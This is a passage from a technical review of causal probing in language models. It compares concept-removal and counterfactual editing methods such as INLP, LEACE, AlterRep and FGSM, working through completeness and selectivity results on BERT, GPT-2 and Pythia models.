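A larger ε allows every edit that a smaller one does, plus others, so a thorough search should never do worse on the interventional probe. It also allows more damage. Canby and colleagues test 29 values from 0.005 to 5. Davies and colleagues had chosen 0.1 for BERT, because at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage, while smaller values changed only a few predictions. Changing each of the state's 768 numbers by 0.1 moves it a distance of about 2.8.

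These sources also disagree about which kind of method is easier to control. Ravfogel and colleagues saw an advantage in AlterRep over Tucker and colleagues' gradient-based method because a single number with a clear geometric meaning sets the size of AlterRep's edit. Davies and colleagues consider fine control a strength of gradient methods, and the limit ε on the size of the edit largely answers Ravfogel and colleagues' objection. But Davies and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods can't offer the kind of guarantee against damage that INLP can.

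### The same setting on two sentences

A strength setting that works well for one sentence can work badly for another. In "the boy with the key", both nouns are singular and the simplified state is (2, 2). The table gives the edited state for each sentence, with completeness (C) and selectivity (S) measured with the same validation probe.

| Edit | "keys", from (2, −2) | C | S | "key", from (2, 2) | C | S |
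|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.8, −2.4) | 0.62 | 0.96 | (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | (−0.4, −2.8) | 0.60 | 0.93 | (−2.8, 0.4) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | (−4, −4) | 0.98 | 0.89 | (−10, −2) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | (1, −3) | 0.27 | 0.92 | (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | (−2, −6) | 0.88 | 0.87 | (−2, −2) | 0.88 | 0.14 |

For "keys", α = 4 is clearly better than α = 1. For "key", α = 4 turns the second noun plural along with the first. The probe's tilt is the same in both cases, but "keys" was already plural, so pushing it further toward plural hardly changes the validation probe's output. AlterRep also moves the second state twice as far as the first, because the second starts twice as far from the boundary, while FGSM moves both by the same amount.

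The second kind of sentence is about six times as common in Canby and colleagues' test data. If real probes are tilted in this way, those sentences will largely determine the average selectivity, and the setting that works best overall will be too weak for some of the other sentences.

### The six methods side by side

None of the six methods accounts for the non-target property when computing an edit. They limit damage only by deleting few directions or keeping the change small. Davies and colleagues suggest penalizing edits that change probes' predictions of other properties, but leave this to future work.

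| Method | Linear? | Type | Strength setting | What the method itself optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Yes | Removal | Rank r | The accuracy of a new linear probe in each round, whose direction it then deletes |
| RLACE | Yes | Removal | Rank r | The loss of the best remaining linear probe, which it makes as high as possible |
| AlterRep | Yes | Counterfactual | α | Nothing beyond INLP's probes, which it moves to the new value by a fixed formula |
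| FGSM | No | Counterfactual | ε | The probe's loss for the new value, lowered in one step |
| PGD | No | Counterfactual | ε | The same loss, lowered in many steps |
| AutoAttack | No | Counterfactual | ε | A changed prediction from the probe, sought with several attacks |

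## What theory says about changing one property alone

The six methods do not account for the non-target property, so whether an edit leaves that property unchanged depends on how the probes and hidden states happen to align. For linear probes, the amount of unintended change depends on only one angle.

### The angle between two probes

Take two linear probes whose weights have length 1: w_c for the target property and w_e for the non-target one. Let θ be the angle between them. With one probe and α = 1, AlterRep reflects the hidden state across the target probe's boundary:

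h' = h − 2(w_c·h) × w_c

Multiplying both sides by w_e gives the non-target probe's new score. For vectors of length 1, w_c·w_e is cos θ, so:

w_e·h' = w_e·h − 2(w_c·h) cos θ

Suppose w_c·h = 2, cos θ = 0.3, and the non-target score starts at 1.0. The reflection moves that score by −1.2, to −0.2. With the same logistic curve as before, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.45, and selectivity is about 0.62. Deleting the direction instead of reflecting it would move the score half as far and give a selectivity of 0.82. AlterRep with α = 4 would move the score by −3 and give a selectivity of 0.16.

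At θ = 90 degrees, cos θ is 0 and the non-target score doesn't change, however large α is. These linear edits therefore need not trade one measure for the other. (FGSM is an exception, because it changes every number by ε instead of moving along w_c. Weights in the directions (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are perpendicular, but an FGSM step with ε = 1 still changes the non-target score by 0.63.)

Even when the two probes' directions are not perpendicular, an edit can change the target score without changing the non-target score, unless the directions are parallel. The edit moves along w_c − cos θ × w_e, which is perpendicular to w_e. The move has to be 1/sin θ times as long, which is only 5 percent longer in this example. But the researcher has to know w_e in advance, along with the probe direction for every other property worth protecting.

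In the example of the boy and his keys, the interventional probe's weights of (3, 1) caused the damage because they are at about 72 degrees to the "keys" direction instead of 90.

### Why a probe tilts

A tilt is no surprise if using the nearby noun makes the probe more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can happen even when there is no accuracy to gain. They make three assumptions that should favor a clean probe, or at least not obviously hurt it:

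- The target property and the other properties occupy separate numbers in the hidden state.
- The target's own numbers are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
- Among the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the other numbers also happen to separate the two values.

They also assume max-margin training, which looks for the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. (Logistic regression ends up at the same boundary under mild conditions, if the classes are separable and training goes on long enough.)

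Suppose the training data contains (1, 2) and (2, −2) for singular subjects, and (−1, −2) and (−2, 2) for plural ones. The first number alone is enough to classify all four. With weights (1, 0), the nearest states are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The nouns agree in both of these states, so putting a little weight on the second number moves them further away. The best weights are proportional to (4, 1), which put every state at a distance of about 1.46. Both probes have perfect accuracy, but max-margin training picks the one that also uses the second number.

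The general proof works the same way. For a small tilt, the loss from relying less on the target's own numbers is proportional to the square of the tilt, while the gain at the borderline examples is proportional to the tilt itself. The gain therefore exceeds the loss whenever the tilt is small enough.

The third assumption may be easy to meet in practice, because there are often few borderline examples and some combination of the hundreds of other numbers will usually separate them. However, the proof shows only that the probe puts some weight on the wrong features. It gives no minimum for that weight, and by the formula above, a tiny tilt does little damage.

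### What the tilt does to removal

Kumar and colleagues derive several ways that nullspace methods can damage a representation. If the probe is tilted, the first round of INLP mixes the properties, as when (2, −2) became (0.8, −2.4). Later rounds can't undo this, because each projection discards information. If a probe relied entirely on the wrong features, the round would damage those features and leave the target untouched. With enough rounds, the whole state can shrink to zero.

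They also analyze adversarial removal, which trains part of a network to do its main task while making a probe for the unwanted property fail. They prove that a network that keeps the property can have a larger margin on the main task than one without it, even when the probe is no more accurate on the first network than on the second. Training may therefore produce the network that keeps the property.

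Kumar and colleagues' experiments drop the simplifying assumptions. Most use RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned for a classification task. In one, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove is the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They varied how often the task label and the property agreed, starting from 50 percent, where the two are uncorrelated.

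They then applied INLP to a classifier they had trained on data where the property never varied, so the classifier didn't use the property. Correct removal would have left its accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance at every level of correlation above 50 percent. On two tasks with Twitter data, it fell below 60 percent.

On a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. But it eventually fell to chance even with no correlation, so some of the damage seems to come from the number of rounds alone.

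Stopping INLP early caused a different problem, making the classifier more dependent on the property INLP was supposed to remove. In the synthetic data, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the unwanted property was sentence length. When the two labels agreed 80 percent of the time, accuracy dropped about seven rounds in. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

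This is a serious problem for amnesic probing. Researchers using that method take a drop in accuracy after removing a property as evidence that the model was using it, an inference that would have been wrong here.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE calculates its edit from averages and covariances instead of training a probe. The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the property better than one that ignores the hidden state. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to two simpler conditions: the average hidden state is the same for every value of the property, and no number in the state covaries with the property.

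Because the usual loss functions are convex, a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if we replaced every state with the average for its class. If those averages are identical, the states don't help the classifier predict the class.

For a property with two values, let a be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The edit is:

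h' = h − [a·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / a·Σ⁻¹a] × a

LEACE deletes a single direction, like one round of INLP, but it uses the correlations between the numbers in the state to calculate how much to subtract. Among all edits that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant, and that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the state.

In the earlier RLACE example, where the two nouns agree in two thirds of sentences, LEACE sets the first number to 0 and subtracts a third of the first number's old value from the second. This changes the boy's state from (2, −2) to (0, −2.67). Completeness is 1, compared with 0.62 for RLACE, and selectivity is 0.94.

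LEACE also deletes few directions. It removes part of speech, which has 18 categories, by deleting 17 directions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the edit, so a probe may still detect traces of the property in new sentences. Like INLP, LEACE protects only against linear classifiers, because two classes can have the same average and still be easy to separate with a curved boundary.

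*LEACE* conjectures that hiding a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a state could encode the property cryptographically.

### What a later linear layer can recover

Early work on concept removal assumed that a language model's output layer couldn't use information hidden from linear probes, because that layer is also linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show a gap in this argument in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They start with hidden states that are log-linearly guarded, meaning that logistic regression can't predict the property from them any better than from the overall label frequencies. They ask whether a classifier trained on those states for another task can reveal the property through its predictions.

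"Linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that a linear classifier choosing between two labels can't recover a linearly erased property, under a simplifying assumption about the classifier's probabilities, but that one with more labels can. For example, four clusters of states could sit at the corners of a square, with singular subjects at two opposite corners and plural subjects at the other two. The class averages are identical, so no single straight boundary helps, and LEACE would change nothing. But a classifier with four labels can identify the corner, which reveals the number.

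To test this, they used RLACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained classifiers specifically to leak gender through their labels. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. The information was therefore still there in a usable form, though a model trained for an ordinary purpose might not use it.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so the result for many labels applies to its output in general. The agreement test is closer to the case where the guarantee holds, because it compares only "locks" and "lock", and the difference between their scores is a linear function of the output layer's input. But BERT applies a small nonlinear layer between the final hidden state and that comparison, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

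### When the two properties are correlated

Correlation also makes successful removal hard to define. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. The hidden state stores number on one axis and the choice of verb on the other. Erasing the number axis is the right edit, but the choice of verb still carries 0.88 bits of information about number. This falls to zero only if the choice of verb is erased too, so requiring zero information about number would mean rejecting the correct edit in favor of a destructive one.

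Their solution is to measure information as if the two parts of the state varied independently. They combine the number part from one context with the rest of the state from another, which produces many states that the model would never reach by itself. Under this measure, an ideal subspace for a concept meets four criteria:

- **Erasure:** the rest of the state contains no information about the concept.
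- **Encapsulation:** the subspace contains all the information about the concept.
- **Containment:** once the concept is known, the subspace reveals nothing more about the next word.
- **Stability:** the rest of the state keeps all the other information about the next word.

Erasure and encapsulation roughly correspond to completeness, and containment and stability to selectivity. But these four criteria use the language model's own word probabilities, so they don't depend on a validation probe.

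Searching for the ideal subspace directly is computationally intractable, so Guerner and colleagues tested the one that LEACE finds. They measured stability, erasure and encapsulation, each with an ideal score of 1, for verb number in GPT-2 large and Llama 2. Stability was about 1 in both models, erasure was 0.78 and 0.76, respectively, and encapsulation was only 0.52 and 0.55. Removing a single direction therefore did little harm to anything else, but that direction held only about half of the information about number. Guerner and colleagues couldn't tell whether correlated features or nonlinear encoding caused this.

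He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the target and non-target properties are correlated, LEACE can leave the hidden state covarying with the target within groups that share the same non-target value. The total covariance between the hidden state and the target is the sum of the average covariance within these groups and a part that comes from differences between them. LEACE makes the total zero. If the properties are correlated and the state still linearly distinguishes the non-target values, the between-group part isn't zero, so the within-group part must also be nonzero to cancel it.

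In the simplified states, for example, when the second noun is plural, LEACE leaves the second number at −2.67 if the subject is singular and −1.33 if it is plural. Anyone who knows that the second noun is plural can then use this value to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. He et al. also prove a version for complete statistical independence, so nonlinear removal can't avoid the conflict.

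Their own concern is privacy in medical images. In one set of chest X-rays, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung. After LEACE was applied, an attacker who saw only the image representations was worse at detecting tubes than one who knew only the diagnosis, so a standard check would have found no problem. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still tell from the representations who had a tube.

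TC-LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, removes the linear signal within each group. In the simplified example, it turns (2, −2) into (−0.67, −2). Selectivity is perfect, but completeness is only 0.68, because the smallest edit that removes this signal replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second.

The edit to (0, −2) scores 1 on both completeness and selectivity, so this proof doesn't show that the two must conflict. The edit fails only the test of overall unpredictability, because "keys" remains a clue to the subject's number. Causal probing should preserve this clue, which is also present in ordinary text.

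*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, which tries to limit the damage while keeping the stricter goal. It achieves linear guardedness and also preserves the state's covariance with a chosen task label. He and colleagues show that SPLINCE faces the same conflict as LEACE. For a two-valued property, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, and a linear classifier retrained without regularization would make identical predictions from either result. Causal probing does not retrain the language model, so the choice between the methods could still matter.

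*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive when an edit erases a concept perfectly, and gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure. The method requires the distribution of hidden states over a finite set of possibilities, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Two replies to the critics

Canby and colleagues argue that earlier criticism may not apply to causal probing, partly because critics had shown only that a model could relearn a removed property through further training. Causal probing keeps the model frozen, so the remaining information matters only if the model already uses it.

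This is a good answer to the work on log-linear guardedness, which used newly trained classifiers to find gender. It also weakens Elazar and colleagues' finding that new probes could recover part of speech in later layers. But Canby and colleagues also direct the reply at Kumar and colleagues, to whose experiments it mostly doesn't apply. In their main INLP experiments, Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen after removal, so it could not relearn anything. They retrained it only in an additional test. They had, however, fine-tuned the classifier for its task before removal, so the experiments don't cover a purely pretrained model.

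The reply also does little to address concerns about selectivity. Damage to other properties doesn't depend on relearning, and it may affect a frozen model more because the model can't adapt to the mixed features.

The other reply is that critics had tested only linear concept removal, not counterfactual or nonlinear edits. This seems right for counterfactual edits but is less accurate for nonlinear methods, since *LEACE* cites earlier work on nonlinear removal with kernels, where an edit fitted to one kernel didn't generalize well to others.

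Kumar and colleagues' proof is about the probe, so it also applies to edits other than removal. AlterRep, for example, uses INLP's probes, so any tilt in those probes affects its edits. There is no comparable proof for gradient methods with nonlinear probes. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that all probe-based methods will fail in similar ways.

Canby and colleagues deliberately left the correlation between the nouns in the interventional probes' training data, so their experiments test how much it matters in practice.

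### Is the tradeoff inherent?

Canby and colleagues call the tradeoff between completeness and selectivity "inherent" in their abstract. Their evidence is that stronger edits generally gained completeness and lost selectivity in their measurements. They don't prove that every possible edit must behave this way, and the angle calculation shows that an edit needn't when the probes are linear.

Kumar and colleagues' proof supports the narrower claim that a linear probe trained on correlated data can easily learn a direction that partly follows the other property. The further an edit moves the state along that direction, the more it changes the other property. The tradeoff between completeness and selectivity therefore comes from how these methods choose their direction.

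A tradeoff would be unavoidable if the model stored both properties along the same direction, or if it combined them in a nonlinear way that left no state with the desired pair of values. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for subject number. Training the interventional probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers are independent could test this. If selectivity then stayed high as completeness rose, the correlation in the original training data would be the likely cause of the tradeoff.

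## Validation-probe experiments on five language models

If interventional probes also pick up other properties, edits based on them should cause measurable damage. Canby and colleagues measured this damage in five models: BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. They ran all six methods on BERT, GPT-2 and the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but only INLP, AlterRep and FGSM on the Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

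The first versions of the study tested only BERT and concluded that concept removal was far less reliable than counterfactual edits. Results from the other four models contradicted much of that conclusion.

### The sentences and the probes

The sentences come from a dataset of more than a million Wikipedia sentences for testing verb agreement. Canby and colleagues kept only those where BERT's vocabulary contains both forms of the verb, so that BERT can choose between them at a single gap. The 20 percent of sentences they set aside for testing break down as follows:

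| Subject | No second noun before the gap | Singular second noun | Plural second noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 176,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 |
| Plural | 78,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Completeness can be measured on all of these sentences, about 305,000, but selectivity can be measured only on the roughly 50,000 with a second noun. The reliability score therefore combines averages over two different sets of sentences. If subjects were harder to edit when another noun stood before the gap, the completeness score would show little of that difference.

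Canby and colleagues removed the correlation between the two nouns from the validation probes' training data. They took the largest random subset in which the two properties were independent and each kept its original share of singular and plural. With the proportions in the table, that would mean discarding roughly a quarter of the sentences that have a second noun, because there are too few like the one about the boy. (By Kumar and colleagues' proof, a probe trained on the rest may still tilt slightly.)

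The sentences used to train the interventional probes kept the correlation. This makes the scores realistic, but the scores don't show how much of the damage comes from the editing method and how much from the training data.

In BERT's final layer, the validation probe for the subject's number was right 99.4 percent of the time, and the probe for the second noun's number was right 88.4 percent of the time. Always answering "singular" would be right for about 70 percent of subjects and 82 percent of second nouns, so the second probe makes only about a third fewer errors than a constant guess. Because every selectivity score depends on the second probe, I would trust those scores less than the completeness scores.

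### Six methods in BERT's final layer

Each row of the next table shows a method at the strength where its reliability is highest.

| Method | Best setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.514 |
| PGD | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.509 |
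| INLP | r = 8 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | r = 33 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.429 |

AlterRep scores highest by a wide margin. It made the validation probe assign nearly all its probability to the new value in every sentence, and it damaged information about the second noun only slightly more than the removal methods did. The ordinary average of completeness and selectivity ranks the six methods in the same order as the harmonic mean, although PGD then leads INLP by less than 0.01.

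However, AlterRep's best setting, α = 0.1, seems too small to produce its completeness score of 1.00. If the probes' weights have length 1, this setting moves a state just past the boundary, to a tenth of its original distance. In the simplified example, the boy's state would go from (2, −2) to (0.68, −2.44), with a completeness of only 0.34. Canby and colleagues probably didn't rescale the weights, since their formula has no such step. Without rescaling, the size of the push grows with the square of the weights' length, so α = 0.1 could be a large edit. If so, this value would not be comparable with the default of 4 in the original AlterRep study.

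A completeness of 1.00 at the best setting is also odd, because a weaker edit would normally increase selectivity, and completeness could drop a little and still be high. The best value of α may therefore be below 0.1, in which case AlterRep's reliability on BERT is higher than the table shows.

The gradient methods mostly succeeded in changing the subject's number, but they also greatly altered the probe's reading for the second noun. Their selectivity was 0.40, meaning that this reading moved, on average, 60 percent of the way it could have. A reading of 0.9 for singular would fall to 0.36, so the probe would now classify the noun as plural. If BERT changed its verb after such an edit, an experimenter couldn't tell which noun had caused the change.

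All three gradient methods did best at ε = 0.112, close to the 0.1 that Davies and colleagues had chosen for BERT.

PGD was less complete than FGSM at the same ε, even though it searches more thoroughly. The search optimizes only against the interventional probe, and the validation probe is a different network. PGD's 40 small steps may find changes that exploit quirks of the first probe and have little effect on the second, while FGSM's single step is too coarse to do this. That would explain the gap, but the scores are not enough to confirm this explanation.

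By contrast, INLP and RLACE had low completeness. A removal completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average, when the goal was 0.5. The score doesn't show whether this was the old value or the new one. Both methods also scored below the 0.67 that an edit could get by erasing everything.

The standard errors are all below 0.002, so the choice of test sentences can hardly explain the differences between methods. They don't include any variation that would arise if Canby and colleagues retrained the probes from a different random initialization.

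### Raising the strength

Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, but the pattern differed between methods.

For the gradient methods, completeness kept rising beyond ε = 0.112 until it was nearly perfect, but selectivity fell enough over the same range to lower reliability. The reported completeness of 0.89 for FGSM is therefore not an upper limit. Someone who cared mainly about changing the representation of the subject could choose a larger ε and accept more damage to that of the second noun.

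AlterRep can also reach near-perfect completeness, and its selectivity at that level is much higher than that of the gradient methods. This is better evidence for its advantage on BERT than the single reliability scores, because it compares the methods' side effects when they have changed the target about equally.

The removal methods never reached high completeness at any rank up to 40. RLACE's scores fluctuated at high ranks without improving much, so its best rank of 33 is probably due to noise. If rank 1 was enough to prevent a linear probe from detecting the property, as it was in the gender experiment, increasing the rank would have had little further effect.

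Choosing the best strength on the test sentences inflates a method's score, but with this many sentences the effect should be tiny. The spacing of the settings may matter more. The nearest values of ε tested were 0.092 and 0.136, so the three gradient methods could have somewhat different optimal strengths that the experiment couldn't distinguish.

### The earlier layers of BERT

The ranking on BERT also depended on the layer. All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. In layer 4, PGD and FGSM achieved the highest score of any method in any layer.

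Canby and colleagues searched for the best intervention strength, ε, separately in each layer, so using one fixed ε can't explain why the gradient methods do worse in later layers. Selectivity began to drop at smaller values of ε in those layers, so the methods could change the subject less before they also changed the second noun. Canby and colleagues attribute the decline to using a nonlinear method where a linear one would do, because the extra power causes more unintended changes.

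That is plausible but hard to separate from other differences between layers. For example, the numbers in the hidden state may vary less in one layer than in another, and the same ε is a larger disturbance where they vary less. The gradient methods also allow every number to change by up to ε, whatever its usual range. Scaling the limit separately for each number would help to show whether nonlinearity is the problem.

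Canby and colleagues suggest, based on the layer 4 result, that nonlinear counterfactual edits in early layers may be the most effective approach to causal probing overall. The scores support a narrower claim, because they measure only the hidden state at the edited layer. An edit that scores well in layer 4 may still have little effect on the model's choice of verb if the eight later layers restore the singular number from "boy".

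### Four more models

The best final-layer scores varied widely between models. Because reliability is a harmonic mean, each score sets a minimum for the lower of the two averages. The last column gives the possible range for that lower average in the second model.

| Method | Reliability on BERT | Second model | Reliability there | Weaker average there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | GPT-2 | 0.106 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
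| INLP | 0.464 | Pythia-1.4B | 0.841 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | Pythia-6.9B | 0.519 | 0.35 to 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | Pythia-6.9B | 0.951 | 0.91 to 0.95 |

INLP was nearly useless on GPT-2, but on Pythia-1.4B it was about as reliable as AlterRep had been on BERT. On GPT-2, average completeness was almost certainly low rather than average selectivity, since INLP at low rank barely changes the state and so keeps selectivity high. If so, the validation probe still gave one value a probability of at least 0.94 on average, and INLP had removed almost nothing that the probe could detect.

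INLP's score of 0.841 on Pythia-1.4B means that average completeness and average selectivity must both be at least 0.73. The probe therefore assigned the more likely value an average probability of at most about 0.64, reasonably close to the even split that removal aims for. The score is well above the 0.67 for erasing everything, so INLP was removing the subject's number with some precision.

INLP scored higher than AlterRep on all three Pythia models. This is the study's most surprising result, because AlterRep only adds a push toward the new value after INLP's edit, and on BERT that push appeared to improve a weak edit.

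The comparison somewhat favors INLP, because a 50/50 probe reading gives it a completeness of 1 but gives AlterRep only 0.5. However, raising α was enough to give AlterRep perfect completeness on BERT. If that was also true on Pythia-6.9B, AlterRep's low score there reflects damage to information about the second noun, and its selectivity was at most 0.35 at any setting that gave perfect completeness.

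FGSM improved the most on the largest model. On BERT, it changed the subject but badly disturbed the other noun. On Pythia-6.9B, it scored at least 0.91 on both completeness and selectivity, so the tradeoff between them is not a serious obstacle for this pair of properties in this model. A tradeoff may still appear at higher strengths, but a researcher could stop increasing the strength before it matters.

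Several differences between the models could explain these changes. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia predict each word from only the words before it. They have no masked position and predict the verb from the hidden state of the word just before it. In the boy's sentence that word is "keys", the noun whose number the edit should preserve. Its number may be encoded more strongly in that hidden state than at BERT's gap, which would make it harder to disturb.

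Reading from left to right can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-2 also does this and INLP failed there. Model size may also help, because larger models have hidden states with more dimensions (4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 768 in BERT), which gives directions more room to be nearly perpendicular. By the angle formula, that would reduce the damage to other properties. But AlterRep should benefit too, and it scored only 0.519 on the same model.

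The five models differ in size, training data and reading direction all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these factors matters. EleutherAI trained the same Pythia architecture at several sizes, which makes it possible to study size separately, but Canby and colleagues ran the full set of methods on only one of the three Pythia models.

### From one model to five

The title of the 2024 version ended with "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions", where nullifying means concept removal. A poster by Canby and colleagues for the BERT study included the statement "Nullifying methods are not reliable!" Versions of the paper up to February 2025 reported that removal was far less reliable than counterfactual editing and that linear edits did best in BERT's late layers.

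The version published in December 2025 has a different main result. Its abstract reports that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, and it no longer ranks removal below counterfactual editing. Two earlier findings remain: completeness trades off against selectivity, and more reliable edits tend to change the model's predictions more.

Comparing INLP with AlterRep gave opposite results on BERT and on all three Pythia models. On BERT, INLP scored 0.464 and AlterRep scored 0.835 with the same probes. From this well-controlled comparison, Canby and colleagues reasonably inferred that the weakness lay in the goal of removal itself and not in a particular algorithm, partly because no real English sentence has a subject with no grammatical number. That inference did not generalize to the Pythia models, even though subjects have grammatical number in their sentences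 too.

An inherent flaw in removal should have appeared in those models too. Such a flaw could still be one influence among several, but it can't be strong enough to determine which method performs best in every model.

The large test set did not prevent this error. Around 305,000 sentences are enough to measure a method's reliability on BERT very precisely, but a claim about language models in general would still rest on a single model. The narrow standard errors don't measure how much the scores vary between models, and that variation turned out to be far larger than most of the differences between methods on BERT.

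Canby and colleagues acknowledged the limitation. They chose BERT because researchers had studied it closely and designed many of the methods for models like it. They also argued that testing the framework in a simple setting was more useful than starting with a large model. These were good reasons to begin with BERT, but they gave less support to conclusions about entire families of methods.

Research on steering has similar problems. Earlier studies had mostly tested their methods on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, DoLa, function vectors and task vectors, on models that the original studies hadn't covered, and found that performance varied widely. Steering has a different purpose from causal probing, but both depend on how a particular model arranges information internally, and there is little reason to expect that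 arrangement to be the same across models.

The newer conclusion about nonlinear methods has broader support, but it also has limits. The five models come from only three families, and the main experiments use one grammatical task with two properties. BERT's last three layers are an exception to the conclusion. FGSM is the only nonlinear method compared on the two largest models.

The choice of methods also makes it hard to isolate the effect of nonlinearity. All the nonlinear methods in the study are counterfactual, and the only linear counterfactual method, AlterRep, lacks FGSM's fixed limit on the size of the edit. Running FGSM with a linear interventional probe would keep the limit and remove the nonlinearity. If this version did as well as FGSM with a multilayer probe, the limit would explain FGSM's performance.

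A published ranking of methods is therefore a weak guide to choosing one for a new causal probing experiment. It is safer to measure completeness and selectivity on the experiment's own model, layer and property, and to try at least one method of each kind.

### Does a nonlinear advantage mean nonlinear features?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models encode most or all features as directions in their hidden states. The idea became popular with word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If the hypothesis is true of the subject's grammatical number, a linear method should be able to turn singular into plural by editing the hidden state along some direction.

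In BERT, gradient methods did better in the first nine layers and AlterRep did better in the last three. This may be because BERT encodes number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output. Early hidden states still pass through many nonlinear steps, which could decode a complicated representation, while the final layers have to put the information into a form that the output layer can use. Canby and colleagues also noted that much of the evidence for the hypothesis that models encode concepts linearly comes from the input or final layer, and that the hypothesis may not hold in the layers between. They said their own results neither confirm nor refute it.

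In a left-to-right model like Pythia, only a rescaling step and a linear output layer come after the last hidden state, so the difference between the scores for "locks" and "lock" depends on a single direction in the rescaled state. Any information that Pythia-6.9B uses at that point to choose between the two verbs must therefore be linearly available. Yet FGSM, a nonlinear method, scored 0.951 there, while AlterRep, a linear one, scored 0.519. A nonlinear method can evidently do much better even where the model uses the information linearly.

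This means that a higher reliability score for a nonlinear method isn't enough to show nonlinear encoding. But it doesn't prove that the subject's number is stored only linearly in the final layer, because the validation probe may also detect traces of the number that have no effect on the verb, and those could have any form.

A linear method can also fail when the feature is perfectly linear, as INLP did in the simplified example because its probe was tilted. The hypothesis is that a good direction exists, but INLP or AlterRep may score low only because training on correlated sentences didn't find that direction.

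INLP's success on Pythia-1.4B is mild evidence for the hypothesis. Deleting some directions made the subject's number much harder to read but left the second noun mostly intact, as expected if a fairly small linear part of the state held most of the information. If the validation probe was a multilayer network, as it was for BERT, it could also have detected nonlinear traces, so few can have remained. INLP's near-total failure on GPT-2 is consistent with either a nonlinear representation or a poor choice of directions.

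Comparing the edits themselves would test the hypothesis more directly. FGSM and PGD can push each hidden state in a different direction, but they don't have to. If their successful edits toward plural all pointed in roughly the same direction, a single vector could replace them, and the feature would be linear for practical purposes. If the direction that worked changed from sentence to sentence, and no fixed vector worked nearly as well, that would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a difference in reliability scores.

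## Validation-probe experiments with an intervention that needs no probe

All six methods in the five-model study rely on an interventional probe, so an edit can go wrong if the probe is inaccurate or its direction is off. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* introduces hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which instead takes the direction of the edit from the language model's own output layer. Khorasani and colleagues measured HDMI's completeness, selectivity and reliability on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Pythia-70M, which is smaller than the Pythia models in the five-model study.

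### How HDMI chooses its direction

A language model's output layer has a vector of weights for every word in the vocabulary. A word's score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, plus a constant, and a higher score means a higher probability. HDMI starts from two words. In the boy's sentence, the source word is "locks", which the model prefers, and the target word is "lock", which would be correct if the subject were plural. HDMI changes the hidden state to raise the difference between their scores:

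margin = score of "lock" − score of "locks"

At the last layer, the margin rises fastest along d, the weights for "lock" minus the weights for "locks". This direction is the same for every hidden state, so repeated gradient steps all go the same way. Khorasani and colleagues take 30 steps of size 1:

h' = h + 30 × d

Llama and Pythia rescale the last hidden state before the output layer. The formula doesn't include this step, so the edit presumably comes after the rescaling. The main experiments edit only the last layer. In earlier layers, the best direction depends on the hidden state, and HDMI recalculates it at every step.

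Suppose the model's preference for "locks" over "lock" in the simplified hidden state is the first number plus a tenth of the second. At the boy's state, (2, −2), the model then prefers "locks" by 1.8. Four steps along the direction d = (−1, −0.1) move the state to (−2, −2.4), where the model prefers "lock" by 2.24. With the same validation probe as before, completeness is 0.88 and selectivity is 0.96.

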